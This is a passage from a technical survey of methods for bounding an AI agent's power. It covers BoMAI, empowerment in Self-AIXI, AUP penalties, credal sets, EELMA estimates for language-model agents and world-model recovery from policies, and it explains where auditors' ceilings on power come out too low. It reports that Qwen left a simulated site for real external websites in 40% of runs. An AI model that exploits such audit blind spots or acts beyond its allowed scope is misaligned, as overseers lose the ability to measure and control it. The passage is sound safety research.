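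The evidence for the space assumption is indirect. Cohen and colleagues found that among agents that scored above the median on a public leaderboard of reinforcement-learning tasks, memory use increased with the size of the environment. This supports the idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but the theorem requires a strict comparison between accurate models of the same room. The assumption is false if a leak in the room lets BoMAI influence its rewards during an episode by affecting the outside world. The true environment is then not benign, so the assumption would require it to use more memory than itself, which is impossible.

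Even if everything works as intended, BoMAI is indifferent to power outside the room, not opposed to it. The operator may leave and act on BoMAI's advice, so BoMAI could still have a large influence there. An AUP penalty whose auxiliary rewards all arrive within the episode would not measure any of that influence. Inside the room, BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it will favour correct answers only to the extent that the operator can recognise them.

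### Do universal agents maximise empowerment?

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) argues that idealised Bayesian agents seek power as a direct result of maximising empowerment, as well as to secure future reward. The argument is based on Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that uses a Bayesian mixture of policies, $\zeta$, to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan.

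*Variational empowerment* approximates empowerment by replacing a probability that is hard to compute with an estimate $q$. Hayashi and Takahashi identify $q$ with the agent's prediction of its own actions and derive

$$\text{variational empowerment} = \text{empowerment} - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \text{KL}(\pi^*_i\,\|\,\zeta_i)\Big],$$

where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy and the sum runs over the coming steps. As Self-AIXI learns, $\zeta$ approaches $\pi^*$ and the divergence falls to zero. They conclude that the agent maximises variational empowerment.

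$\zeta$ converges to the optimal policy only if the true environment has a positive prior and the agent's policy class contains $\pi^*$. The paper lists the first condition among its idealised assumptions. If the true environment is missing, the agent can at best learn the optimal policy for its own models. The program in H could correctly predict that it will do nothing, which is optimal in its model when sending earns no task reward. The divergence would then be zero and the program's variational empowerment would be at its maximum of 0 bits, although its actual empowerment is 1 bit.

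The conclusion is too strong even when the true environment is in the class. The divergence measures how far the approximation falls short of empowerment. Reducing it to zero makes the approximation exact, but it doesn't move the agent to a state with more empowerment. Suppose an agent must make a permanent choice between a room that gives a reward of 1 per step but offers no choices, and a room that gives no reward but lets it reach any of eight states. The optimal policy is to enter the first room. Once there, the agent can predict its own actions perfectly, but its empowerment is 0 bits, compared with 3 bits in the second room.

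The derivation also uses two different distributions over actions. Empowerment is a maximum over all distributions, while the divergence term uses the optimal policy's actions. If that policy always takes the same action in a state, the action carries no information about the next state, because an observer who knows the policy already knows the action. The state's empowerment could still be 1 bit if another action leads elsewhere.

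Hayashi and Takahashi add the divergence term to Self-AIXI themselves, although their abstract describes it as an established part of the agent. Its coefficient is $\lambda$ (unrelated to the AUP weight), and setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the original agent. To calculate the term, the agent would need the optimal policy it is trying to learn. The sign is also a problem, because the rule for choosing actions subtracts $\lambda\ln(\pi^*/\zeta)$ from each action's value. If $\pi^*$ gives an action probability 0.9 and $\zeta$ gives it 0.3, a positive $\lambda$ lowers the action's score by $1.1\lambda$, which pushes the agent away from the optimal policy. The main text takes $\lambda$ to be positive, but part of the appendix makes it negative, which would reverse the effect.

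An agent with an explicit reward for empowerment would seek empowerment, but the paper does not derive such a reward from AIXI. In its example, two regions offer the same short-term reward and the agent prefers the one that gives it more control, but the paper already describes that agent as "empowerment-seeking".

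## Computing power over a set of models

The proofs in the previous section require the true environment to be in the model class because each hypothesis must describe the world completely. This requirement is easier to meet if a hypothesis can leave some probabilities open. Such a hypothesis replaces a single probability distribution with a *credal set*, which is a closed and convex set of distributions. (A convex set contains every mixture of its members.) The agent doesn't assign weights to these distributions. It judges each action by its lowest expected reward under any of them, and takes the action whose lowest expected reward is highest.

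In an example from *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), an agent knows only that the probability of red lies between $q_{\min}$ and $q_{\max}$. A bet that pays 100 if the outcome is red is worth $100\,q_{\min}$, and a bet that pays 100 if it is not red is worth $100(1-q_{\max})$. If the limits are 0.3 and 0.6, the bets are worth 30 and 40. The agent uses the low end of the interval for the first bet and the high end for the second, because the worst case depends on which outcome pays.

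Other examples without a cited source are invented, and the discount factor is again 0.9.

### Robust decision processes and infra-Bayesianism

A *robust Markov decision process* applies the worst-case rule to a sequence of decisions. Each action $a$ in each state $s$ has a credal set $C(s,a)$ of distributions over next states, and an imaginary opponent, called nature, may pick any member of it at each step. The worst-case attainable utility satisfies

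$$\underline{V}_R(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_a \min_{P\in C(s,a)} \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\big[\underline{V}_R(s')\big].$$

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, note that this is equivalent to a two-player game in which nature gains whatever the agent loses. Most earlier work on learning in such processes trained the agent in a simulator and surrounded each of the simulator's distributions with a ball of similar ones, which requires an accurate simulator. Appel and Kosoy's agent learns from the real environment, and its hypotheses can be precise about some things and leave others open. For example, a household robot might predict its own movements well but have only a set of distributions for how people will behave, since they may react to how the robot has treated them.

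Their work is part of *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning for agents whose model class cannot contain the true environment. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy, one of the theory's two originators, explained its main guarantee to Filan. If the environment is inside the convex set, the agent gets at least its worst-case expected utility. Averaging over the set would lose this guarantee, because the average is a single distribution that may not match the environment.

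Suppose an agent watches a sequence of bits. The bits in even positions are 0 with probability 0.9, and those in odd positions are always 0. The agent has two precise hypotheses. The first is correct about the even bits but models the odd bits as fair coin tosses. The second models the even bits as fair coin tosses but gives each odd bit a 0.9 chance of being 0. Per pair of bits, the KL divergence from the truth is 0.69 for the first hypothesis and 0.47 for the second, so a Bayesian agent settles on the second. It ends up wrong about the even bits because the hypothesis that was right about them predicted the odd bits poorly. With credal sets, the agent can have the hypothesis that even bits are 0 with probability 0.9 and odd bits can be anything, which is true and which no sequence of odd bits counts against.

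### What the agent is guaranteed

In Appel and Kosoy's framework, the agent makes $T$ decisions. A hypothesis $M$ gives each action $a$ a credal set of distributions over observations, and $f^M(a)$ is the lowest expected reward in that set. The hypothesis is true if the real distribution is always in the set, whatever has happened before. Several hypotheses can be true at once. The agent's regret under $M$ is the largest value of

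$$T\max_a f^M(a) - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]$$

in any environment that is consistent with $M$, where $r_t$ is the reward for decision $t$. If regret grows more slowly than $T$ for every hypothesis in the class, the agent's average reward eventually comes close to, or exceeds, the best worst-case value of any true hypothesis.

For robust decision processes with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ episodes of $h$ steps each, Appel and Kosoy prove that some algorithm keeps regret to about $h\sqrt{S^3AT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Running a hundred times as many episodes therefore makes the bound on average regret per episode about ten times smaller. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

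*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for the special case where each round is separate, the hypotheses are linear constraints on average outcomes, and the possible actions and outcomes each fill a ball. Regret again grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. But the problem becomes NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm probably doesn't exist, if the outcomes fill a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent) or the actions fill a general shape with flat faces. In those cases, finding the action with the best worst case is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis.

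The guarantee can also be useless. A hypothesis that allows anything to happen is always true, but its worst-case value is the lowest possible reward. In the earlier lever example, suppose the light is hidden and stays on or off for long stretches. The hypothesis that each pull succeeds with some probability between 0 and 1 is true, but it guarantees no successes, even if the light is on a tenth of the time. A better guarantee requires a narrower hypothesis that is still true.

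Another limit is that some classes of hypotheses are not *learnable*, meaning that no policy can achieve low regret under every hypothesis in the class. The usual obstacle is a *trap*, an action whose consequences the agent can never undo. Suppose the program in H does not know whether N pays 10 a step or nothing, and can find out only by sending, after which it can't come back. Its regret is high if it sends and N pays nothing, or if it stays and N pays 10. Ordinary learning theory has the same problem. Its positive results assume either that each round or episode starts afresh or that the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever nature does.

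### Updating a set of distributions

An agent that plans ahead has to revise its credal set as it makes observations. *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (adamShimi, 2021) explains why the agent can't just apply Bayes' rule to each distribution separately. Doing so discards the information about which distributions predicted the observation best, and can make the agent abandon a plan that was best at the start.

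Suppose an agent has two models of a game that begins with a fair coin toss. After heads, the agent chooses between a sure payoff of 2 and a gamble. In the first model, tails pays 10 and the gamble pays 0. In the second, tails pays 0 and the gamble pays 6. Before the toss, a plan to gamble is worth 5 in the first model and 3 in the second, while a plan to take the sure payoff is worth 6 and 1. Gambling has the better worst case, 3 against 1. But if the coin lands heads and the agent updates each model separately, the worst cases become 0 for the gamble and 2 for the sure payoff, so the agent switches to the sure payoff.

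An infra-Bayesian agent avoids this by attaching two numbers to each distribution, a scale and an offset. The scale measures how well the distribution predicted the past, and the offset is the expected reward from branches that didn't happen. Here the offset is 5 in the first model and 0 in the second, so the agent still prefers the gamble after heads. But the agent can no longer obtain the reward in the offset, so an estimate of its current power should leave the offset out.

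### The hot-stove objection

The guarantee sets a minimum for the agent's total reward but doesn't determine how the agent reaches it. Critics of the theory give the example of an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. One day the rain stops and the agent finds a coin. None of its hypotheses explains so much good luck, so it is already doing better than its worst case. The guarantee doesn't rule out touching the stove, because the agent could do so and still receive more than the minimum.

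In a formal version of the objection, the agent incurs a loss of 10 for every observation of 1 and a loss of 1 for pressing a useless button. The observations alternate between 0 and 1 whatever the agent does, but each of the agent's hypotheses confines the probability of a 1 to a fixed interval. A policy that presses the button for as long as the observations alternate has an average loss of 6 a step, when never pressing it would give 5. Yet the policy has low regret under every hypothesis. If the interval excludes probabilities near 1, a long alternating sequence is very unlikely. If it includes them, the worst case is a 1 at almost every step, and the resulting loss of about 10 a step exceeds the 6 from pressing the button while the observations alternate.

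The agent can avoid this mistake if it also has the hypothesis that every second observation is 0 and the others can be anything. In the worst case under this hypothesis, the agent loses 5 per step, so pressing the button adds a regret of 1 per step. But the agent may make a similar mistake with any other pattern that its hypotheses don't cover. It is unclear which class of hypotheses would be broad enough to prevent this and still small enough to use.

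Proponents reply that a natural learning algorithm does better than the regret bound requires. For example, an algorithm that picks a hypothesis that fits the data and follows the best policy for it would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made this worthwhile. They add that an agent with a rich enough model class can never be certain that touching the stove has no hidden benefit, so it may have to test this occasionally. The first reply makes the odd behaviour less likely in practice, but the theorem still covers algorithms that behave oddly.

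### Experiments

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe what they call the first working agent of this kind. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. When they gave it a single distribution instead of a set, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as the theory predicts.

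Their second test gave the agent a choice of two arms. At each step, an unknown process set the first arm's probability of giving a reward of 1 between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second arm's between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always took the second arm, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per step. This agent can lose at most 0.3 per step compared with the better arm, while an agent that always takes the first arm can lose 0.5. The Bayesian agents compared with it each started certain of one extreme case. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

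The agent also handled Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects the agent to leave a second box behind. The agent took only the first box whenever the predictor's accuracy made that the better policy. It already knew the payoffs and the accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

The most informative test was a "trap bandit". One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent wasn't told which. In a risky world, the better arm could also give a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent treated the safe and risky worlds as a credal set, while the Bayesian agents gave the risky world a prior probability. The table shows results for agents that always took the action that looked best.

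| Chance that the world is risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, prior 0.99 | 4% | 9.6 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 65% | 609.6 |
| 0.01 | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 0.01 | Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Thompson sampling barely helped the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior, whose median regret was still 595.2. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a high regret of 39.6, as much as an agent loses by taking the poorer arm 99 times.

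These experiments show that a credal set can protect an agent from a badly chosen prior. They don't test what happens when the true world is missing from the agent's hypotheses, because the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior gave the risky world a probability of 0.01, and the infra-Bayesian agent's set always included the true world. Aryal and colleagues also report that their agent's regret grows linearly with time, and that extending the method to large hypothesis classes and continuous states remains an open problem.

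### A ceiling on power needs the highest value

An agent that wants to be sure of a minimum reward should use the worst case. A designer who wants to limit the agent's power has the opposite concern, because the danger is that the agent can do more than expected. The designer therefore needs the largest attainable utility in the set:

$$\overline{V}_R(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_a \max_{P\in C(s,a)} \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\big[\overline{V}_R(s')\big].$$

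The only change is that nature now helps the agent. If the real transition probabilities are in the sets, the true attainable utility lies between $\underline{V}_R(s)$ and $\overline{V}_R(s)$. The upper value can also be easier to compute. In Kosoy and Pathak's two hard cases, maximising over actions and outcomes together is an ordinary convex optimisation problem when the hypothesis is known.

Suppose engineers try "send" 14 times in a test copy of the program's machine, and it never works. They can be 95% confident that its chance of success there is below 0.2. They add N to the program's model and let "send" succeed with an unknown probability $p$ between 0 and 0.2, leaving the program in H if it fails. For a given $p$,

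$$V^*(H) = \frac{1+90p}{0.1+0.9p},$$

and the AUP penalty for "send" is $0.1\,V^*(H) - 1$.

| $p$ | $V^*(H)$ | POWER | AUP penalty | One-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 0.1 | 52.6 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 0.05 bits |
| 0.2 | 67.9 | 7.4 | 5.8 | 0.11 bits |
| 1 (the truth) | 91 | 10 | 8.1 | 1 bit |

One-step empowerment rises more slowly than attainable utility because it counts only one attempt.

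The worst case for reward is $p = 0$, where sending has no penalty. The task from the first section gives a reward of 0.05 for sending, so the program would send. At the upper limit of $p$, the scaled penalty is $0.67 \times 5.8/62.1$, or about 0.062, which is more than the reward, so the program stays in H. Any upper limit above about 0.04 would have kept it there.

But the test copy had no network connection. On the real machine "send" always works, so the true attainable utility of 91 and the true penalty of 8.1 are outside the calculated ranges. The upper estimate was high enough for this task, but if the reward were 0.064, the program would send, although the true scaled penalty of 0.065 would have stopped it. A credal set makes it easier to include the true environment, but if the set excludes it, the upper estimate may still be too low.

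An AUP penalty compares two values, and both must come from the same model. In the earlier example of a hidden action, "move" leads to state A and the no-op leads to state B. Suppose the set contains four models, in which the hidden action is available in both states, in A only, in B only or in neither. The upper values of A and B are 92 and 91, and the lower values are 20 and 10, so the discounted differences are 0.9 and 9. But in the model where only A has the hidden action, the values are 92 and 10 and the penalty is 73.8. The correct upper bound is therefore the largest penalty in any one model.

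The tightest upper bound on POWER, too, comes from calculating it within each model and taking the largest result. Suppose an agent has no choices. In one model it moves to state X at the next step and stays there, and in the other it moves to state Y and stays there. Two reward functions are equally likely. One gives a reward of 1 per step only in X, and the other gives the same reward only in Y. POWER is 1/2 in both models. Choosing the more favourable model separately for each reward function gives 1, which is a valid upper bound but twice as high as necessary.

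### The cost of a wide set

A designer could try to ensure that the set contains the true environment by assuming that any untried action might lead to any state. The upper value of such an action is then the current reward plus $\gamma$ times the highest attainable utility in any state. R-MAX uses a similar assumption to encourage exploration, but in a power penalty the assumption discourages exploration.

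Suppose the program has two untried actions, "send" and "print". In the true environment, "send" leads to N and "print" does nothing. The set contains every model in which each action leads to H, to N or to a permanent "off" state that gives no reward. In one of these models, "send" leads to N and "print" switches the program off, so printing has the same penalty as the earlier action "wipe", 81.9. Another model swaps the two outcomes, so the ceiling for "send" is also 81.9. The true penalties are 8.1 for "send" and 0 for "print". With $\lambda = 0.67$, the program would not print unless the task's reward were more than about 0.66.

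The hypotheses in Appel and Kosoy's proof for robust decision processes would have the same effect. Each one constrains the outcome of one recommended action in each state and leaves the outcomes of all other actions unconstrained. The agent can still learn to earn a guaranteed reward by following the recommended actions, but an upper bound on its power would have to allow for the best possible outcome of every other action.

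If an auditor uses a set that the agent has learned, the opposite problem can arise, and the calculated ceiling could be too low. Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm starts with a very small set of possible average outcomes and enlarges it when it observes something that doesn't fit. It may never learn about outcomes that nature could produce but doesn't, and it doesn't need to, since they never reduce its reward. But some of those outcomes might increase the agent's power.

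Even a set that lets every action lead to any state covers only the states in the model. If N is not among them, the upper value of H is still 10. To allow for unknown states, the designer can add an imaginary state that gives the highest possible reward. If rewards can't exceed 10, the ceiling for H is then $1 + 0.9 \times 100 = 91$, which also holds if the model omits some actions. This ceiling requires no knowledge of the environment beyond the limit on rewards, so it doesn't help the designer tell a powerful program from a weak one.

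### Choosing the set

A designer can choose a credal set by taking a ball around the model's prediction. For the program in H, the model predicts that "send" has no effect. If the model has a state N, a ball of radius 0.2 in total variation distance lets "send" reach N with any probability $p$ up to 0.2. A ball defined by the KL divergence of the possible distributions from the model's prediction excludes N at any finite radius, because the model gives N probability zero. With the direction reversed, the divergence is $-\ln(1-p)$, and a radius of 0.223 allows values of $p$ up to 0.2.

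*Smoothed adversaries*, which Kosoy and Pathak discuss as another kind of credal set, have a similar weakness. The set contains every distribution that gives no outcome more than $1/\sigma$ times its probability under a fixed base distribution. If the base distribution gives N a probability of 0.02 and $\sigma$ is 0.1, the highest probability N can have is again 0.2. If the base distribution gives N zero probability, so does every distribution in the set, whatever the value of $\sigma$.

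*Credal Learning Theory* (2024) proposes inferring the set from several training sets that may come from different distributions. It derives error bounds for finite classes of hypotheses, whether or not the class is assumed to contain the truth. Data from several machines could show how much the effect of "send" varies, but if none of the machines had a network connection, a set based only on that variation would still leave out N.

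An auditor can also use an independent description of the system to decide which actions need a wide set. Suppose the machine's permissions give "send" access to the network but allow "print" only to write to a local screen. The auditor could then let "send" lead to H, N or "off" and treat "print" as having no effect. The penalty is now at most 9 for "send" and at most 0 for "print". The 9 is what the program would lose if sending switched it off and there were no other route to N. The penalty again distinguishes the two actions, if the description of the permissions is correct.

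## Measuring power from what the agent does

A ceiling on power calculated from a machine's permissions is too low if someone has described the permissions wrongly. An auditor can also record what happens when the agent acts. The real environment produces these outcomes, so the records can include a route that is in nobody's model. Examples without a cited source are again invented and use a discount factor of 0.9.

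### A lower bound on empowerment

Empowerment suits this approach because it depends only on actions and later sensor readings. Suppose an auditor draws the agent's action $A$ from a distribution $\pi$, lets the environment respond, and records the reading $S$. The information that the action carries to the reading is

$$I(A;S) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\log_2\frac{p(A\mid S)}{\pi(A)}\Big],$$

where $p(a\mid s)$ is the true probability that the action was $a$ when the reading is $s$. The auditor doesn't know $p$, because it depends on the true transition probabilities. In its place the auditor uses a *decoder* $q(a\mid s)$, which is any rule that assigns probabilities to the actions after seeing the reading. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ inside the logarithm gives

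$$I(A;S) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\log_2\frac{q(A\mid S)}{\pi(A)}\Big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid S)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid S)\big)\big].$$

The KL divergence is never negative, so the first term on the right is at most $I(A;S)$. Empowerment is the largest value of $I(A;S)$ over all distributions of actions, so it is also at least as large as the first term, which is called the *variational lower bound*. The bound holds for any decoder, but a poor decoder makes it loose. The variational empowerment in the discussion of Self-AIXI is a bound of this kind, with the agent's prediction of its own actions as the decoder.

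Suppose the program in H chooses between "send" and the no-op by tossing a fair coin, and someone restores it to H after each trial. The auditor's decoder gives "send" a probability of 0.9 if the program ends up in N, and gives the no-op a probability of 0.9 if the program stays in H. On the real machine, each trial contributes $\log_2(0.9/0.5)$, or 0.85 bits. The auditor therefore learns, without a transition model, that the program's empowerment is at least 0.85 bits. The true value is 1 bit.

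If the outcomes come from the program's own model, every trial ends in H. The same decoder then scores 0.85 on the no-ops and $-2.32$ on the sends, an average of about $-0.74$, and no decoder can average above 0. The inequality still holds, but it now bounds estimated power. It is easy to use the model's outcomes by mistake when an agent trains or tests itself inside a learned simulator.

The bound is an average over all possible trials, but the auditor has only some of them. If each reading includes a unique timestamp, a decoder can memorise which action went with which timestamp and score a full bit on those trials, even if the action has no effect. The auditor should therefore fit the decoder on one set of trials and score it on another.

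A high score on fresh trials is evidence of power, but a low score is only weak evidence that the agent lacks it. The decoder may be poor, or the agent may rarely have taken the action that matters. If the program sends in 1% of trials, even a perfect decoder scores only 0.08 bits, and if the program never sends, the score cannot exceed zero. The auditor may also have logged too little, for instance by recording the earlier printing program's messages but not its delays.

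An auditor would need an upper bound on empowerment to certify that it is low. For any fixed distribution $r$ over readings, empowerment is at most the largest divergence $\text{KL}(p(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,r)$ over the actions $a$. But calculating this bound requires knowing the true distribution of readings after every action, including actions nobody has tried.

### Estimates for language-model agents

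In 2015, Mohamed and Rezende proposed variational estimates of empowerment for settings with too many possible observations to list. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) adapts the idea to agents that read and write text. Its method, EELMA, uses records of what the agent observed, what it did and what it observed later, but no information about goals or rewards.

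*Effective empowerment* is the average of $I(a_t; s_* \mid s_t)$ over the states $s_t$ that the agent visits. The actions $a_t$ come from the agent's own policy, and $s_*$ is the state a random number of steps later. This average measures the influence the agent exercises, which may be much less than the most it could.

Counting outcomes fails for text because many sentences can describe the same state. EELMA instead turns each text into an embedding and trains two scoring functions to pick the true later observation out of a batch that also contains observations from other runs. One function takes the current observation and the action as input, and the other takes only the observation. The average difference between their scores estimates how much the action adds to predicting the later observation.

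Each function's training objective is a lower bound on an amount of information, but the difference between two lower bounds need not be a lower bound on the true difference. If the true amounts are 1.5 and 1.0 bits and the bounds are 1.4 and 0.7, the bounds differ by 0.7 bits, but the true amounts differ by only 0.5. Song and colleagues acknowledge that some bias can remain after training. Some of their estimates are negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. An auditor who needs a guaranteed minimum should use the decoder bound.

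The estimates were accurate in text versions of a gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the researchers could calculate the true values. Their rank correlation with those values was 0.80 to 0.94. With reworded observations, EELMA's root-mean-square error was about 0.05 bits in the gridworld and 0.13 in the puzzle, compared with 0.30 and 0.44 for direct counting.

In the same games, effective empowerment sometimes fell far below the maximum available. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason step by step, it dropped from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle. The agents could still make the same moves, so the maximum had not changed. An agent that scores low without reasoning, or with too little memory, may score much higher after a change of prompt.

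Song and colleagues used WebArena, a set of simulated websites, to test four models from 2025 or earlier: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B. Estimated empowerment rose with task performance on three of the four sites, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. There was no such relationship on the shopping site, possibly because the tasks there depended on reasoning about prices.

On the simulated Reddit, Qwen did badly at its tasks but had a high empowerment estimate. In 40% of its runs, it left the simulation for external websites, such as the real Reddit. Song and colleagues treat this as a distortion because they want to measure general capability. But for someone auditing an agent's power, the result is encouraging, because the estimate reflected Qwen's access to websites that were not part of the test.

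High empowerment scores can also be misleading. In a customer-service benchmark where every model failed nearly all the retail tasks, the smaller models scored higher than the larger ones. This was because they called tools that didn't exist, and each call produced a different error message. This influence over later observations counts as empowerment by definition, but it gives the agent no useful power.

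The test closest to the earlier example of fetching a password used a modified shopping site. The agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in before it could reach the administration panel. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, did this in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid credentials scored 0.27 bits on average and typing invalid ones $-0.09$, although logging in earned no reward. Most of the reliable difference came from the password, since a valid username alone does not give access.

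GPT-4o without memory and GPT-4o-mini never logged in. Their records contain no examples of what an administrator can do, so an estimate based only on those records could not show that typing the right password would increase their power. Song and colleagues add that the measure doesn't capture indirect influence over what other agents believe and decide.

### Recovering a transition model from a policy

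An auditor may want the transition probabilities themselves, in order to calculate POWER or an AUP penalty. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that a policy contains them if the agent is good enough at reaching many goals. Their procedure estimates the probability $p$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to outcome $s'$:

1. Offer the agent a choice of two goals. Both require it to return to $s$ and take $a$ a total of $N$ times. Under the first goal, $s'$ must follow at most $k$ times, and under the second, more than $k$ times.
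2. Require a different first action for each goal, so that the agent's first action shows which one it has chosen.
3. Start with $k=0$ and raise it until the agent chooses the first goal. This value of $k$, divided by $N$, estimates $p$.

An ideal agent chooses whichever goal is more likely to succeed. The number of times $s'$ follows has a binomial distribution, so the agent switches at the median, which is close to $Np$. If $p = 0.3$ and $N = 10$, the chance of at most two occurrences is 0.38 and of at most three is 0.65, so the agent switches at $k = 3$ and the estimate is 0.3.

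Real agents aren't ideal. Suppose that for each of these goals the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. The estimate $\hat p$ then satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N(1-\delta)}}.$$

Richens and colleagues write this in terms of the goal's depth, which is the number of subgoals in sequence and equals $2N+1$. With $p = 0.3$, $N = 100$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.048. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent gives the same accuracy if it can handle 900 tries.

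The theorem makes no assumption about how the agent works or how its designers trained it, but it does assume that

- the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its probabilities don't change;
- some sequence of actions leads from every state to every other;
- the agent observes the state fully and doesn't choose its actions at random.

The agent must also be able to pursue goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent concerned only with the next state need not have learned any transition probability. For example, if all actions lead to $s'$ with the same probability, every choice is optimal whatever that probability is.

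The procedure tends to miss rare transitions. In an earlier example, "send" succeeded with probability 0.01 but added a lot to attainable utility. Suppose this program could return to H after each success. With up to 68 tries, zero successes is more likely than not, so an ideal agent would choose "at most 0" and the estimate would be zero. The agent would have to handle at least 69 tries for the route to show up in the estimate.

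Even accurate estimates of each probability may not be enough to calculate power. Suppose an action has five equally likely outcomes. With $N = 100$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the recovered distribution can differ from the true one by about 0.105 in total variation. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the estimate of attainable utility, on a scale from 0 to 10, can be off by up to 9.5 under the usual simulation bound and 4.9 under the tight bound. Reducing the usual bound to 0.95 would require goals with 10,000 tries.

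Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each of several amounts of random experience. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Steps of experience | Goal depth up to 10 | Up to 50 | Up to 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
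| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the theorem's error bound useless, but the procedure still worked. Longer goals helped only up to a point, presumably because more questions can't recover what the agent hasn't learned. Each agent planned with an explicit transition model that the procedure did not see. The experiment therefore shows that an auditor can recover a model from behaviour, but it did not test the case where the policy contains a route that the agent's explicit model omits.

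### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random. For these agents, the auditor looks for the value of $k$ at which the agent stops favouring the second goal. This works only if $\delta$ is below 1/2, because an agent that tosses a coin every time still does at least half as well as possible, and the auditor learns nothing from its choices. The error bound is also wider, rising from 0.048 to 0.074 in the example with $p = 0.3$, $N = 100$ and $\delta = 0.1$.

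Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals the agent must be good at. A goal such as "exactly three occurrences in ten tries" accepts 120 sequences. For agents that don't choose at random, goals that accept only two sequences are enough, such as "$s'$ follows on each of the next two tries, or on none of the next five". The error then shrinks as $1/N$, apart from a logarithmic factor, instead of $1/\sqrt N$.

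More surprisingly, the bound for random agents still holds in environments that the agent cannot fully observe, even if every state looks the same. This is because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. An agent can satisfy them by moving at random, without knowing when it has succeeded, and needs knowledge of the environment only to choose between the two goals at the start. Assuming that it chooses well therefore already assumes that it has knowledge of hidden states. If the goals referred only to observations, the agent might not need this knowledge, and Cifuentes leaves open which probabilities an auditor could then recover.

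The lever works only when a light is on, but an agent that ignores the light believes that each pull succeeds with probability 0.1. Asked about ten pulls with the light on, it prefers "at most one success" to "more than one", so the auditor infers a probability of 0.1 when the true probability is 1. The agent fails the theorem's condition because it chooses an outcome that cannot happen over one that is certain, so this result doesn't contradict the theorem. But the auditor cannot detect that failure from the answers alone.

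### Routes the agent uses and routes it doesn't

An agent's policy can use a route that its explicit model leaves out. Suppose training has taught the printing program to print slowly when that is useful, although its explicit model ignores speed. If the program also handles the either-or goals about delays competently, the auditor can recover the effect of slow printing from its choices and then add slow printing to the model used to calculate power.

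The auditor has to name the state, the action and the outcome before asking. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions, and finding the switching point for each by repeated halving takes about seven questions if $N = 100$. The procedure can confirm or measure a suspected route, but it doesn't search for routes the auditor hasn't thought of, such as one through printing speed.

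The agent's answers about a route it has never used may only repeat its mistake. Richens and colleagues point out that if an agent acts competently according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model. In the model used by the program in H, sending never reaches N, so the program always chooses "at most 0" and the auditor recovers a probability of zero. The program's real environment also violates one of the theorem's assumptions, because nothing leads back from N to H.

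Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study the related problem of predicting what an agent will do in an environment where nobody has observed it. They assume that a world model guides the agent, and derive bounds on its behaviour that set a theoretical limit on prediction from behavioural data alone.

### Limiting the rate of bad outcomes

An auditor may not need to know how powerful the agent is if the designer can control how often it causes trouble. *Conformal Decision Theory* (2023) gives a way to do this without a correct model. The designer starts with a family of decision rules that differ in a level of caution $\lambda$, such as the weight on a penalty. After decision $t$, the designer observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the caution by

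$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the average loss the designer will tolerate and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. Bad outcomes make the agent more cautious, and good ones let it relax a little.

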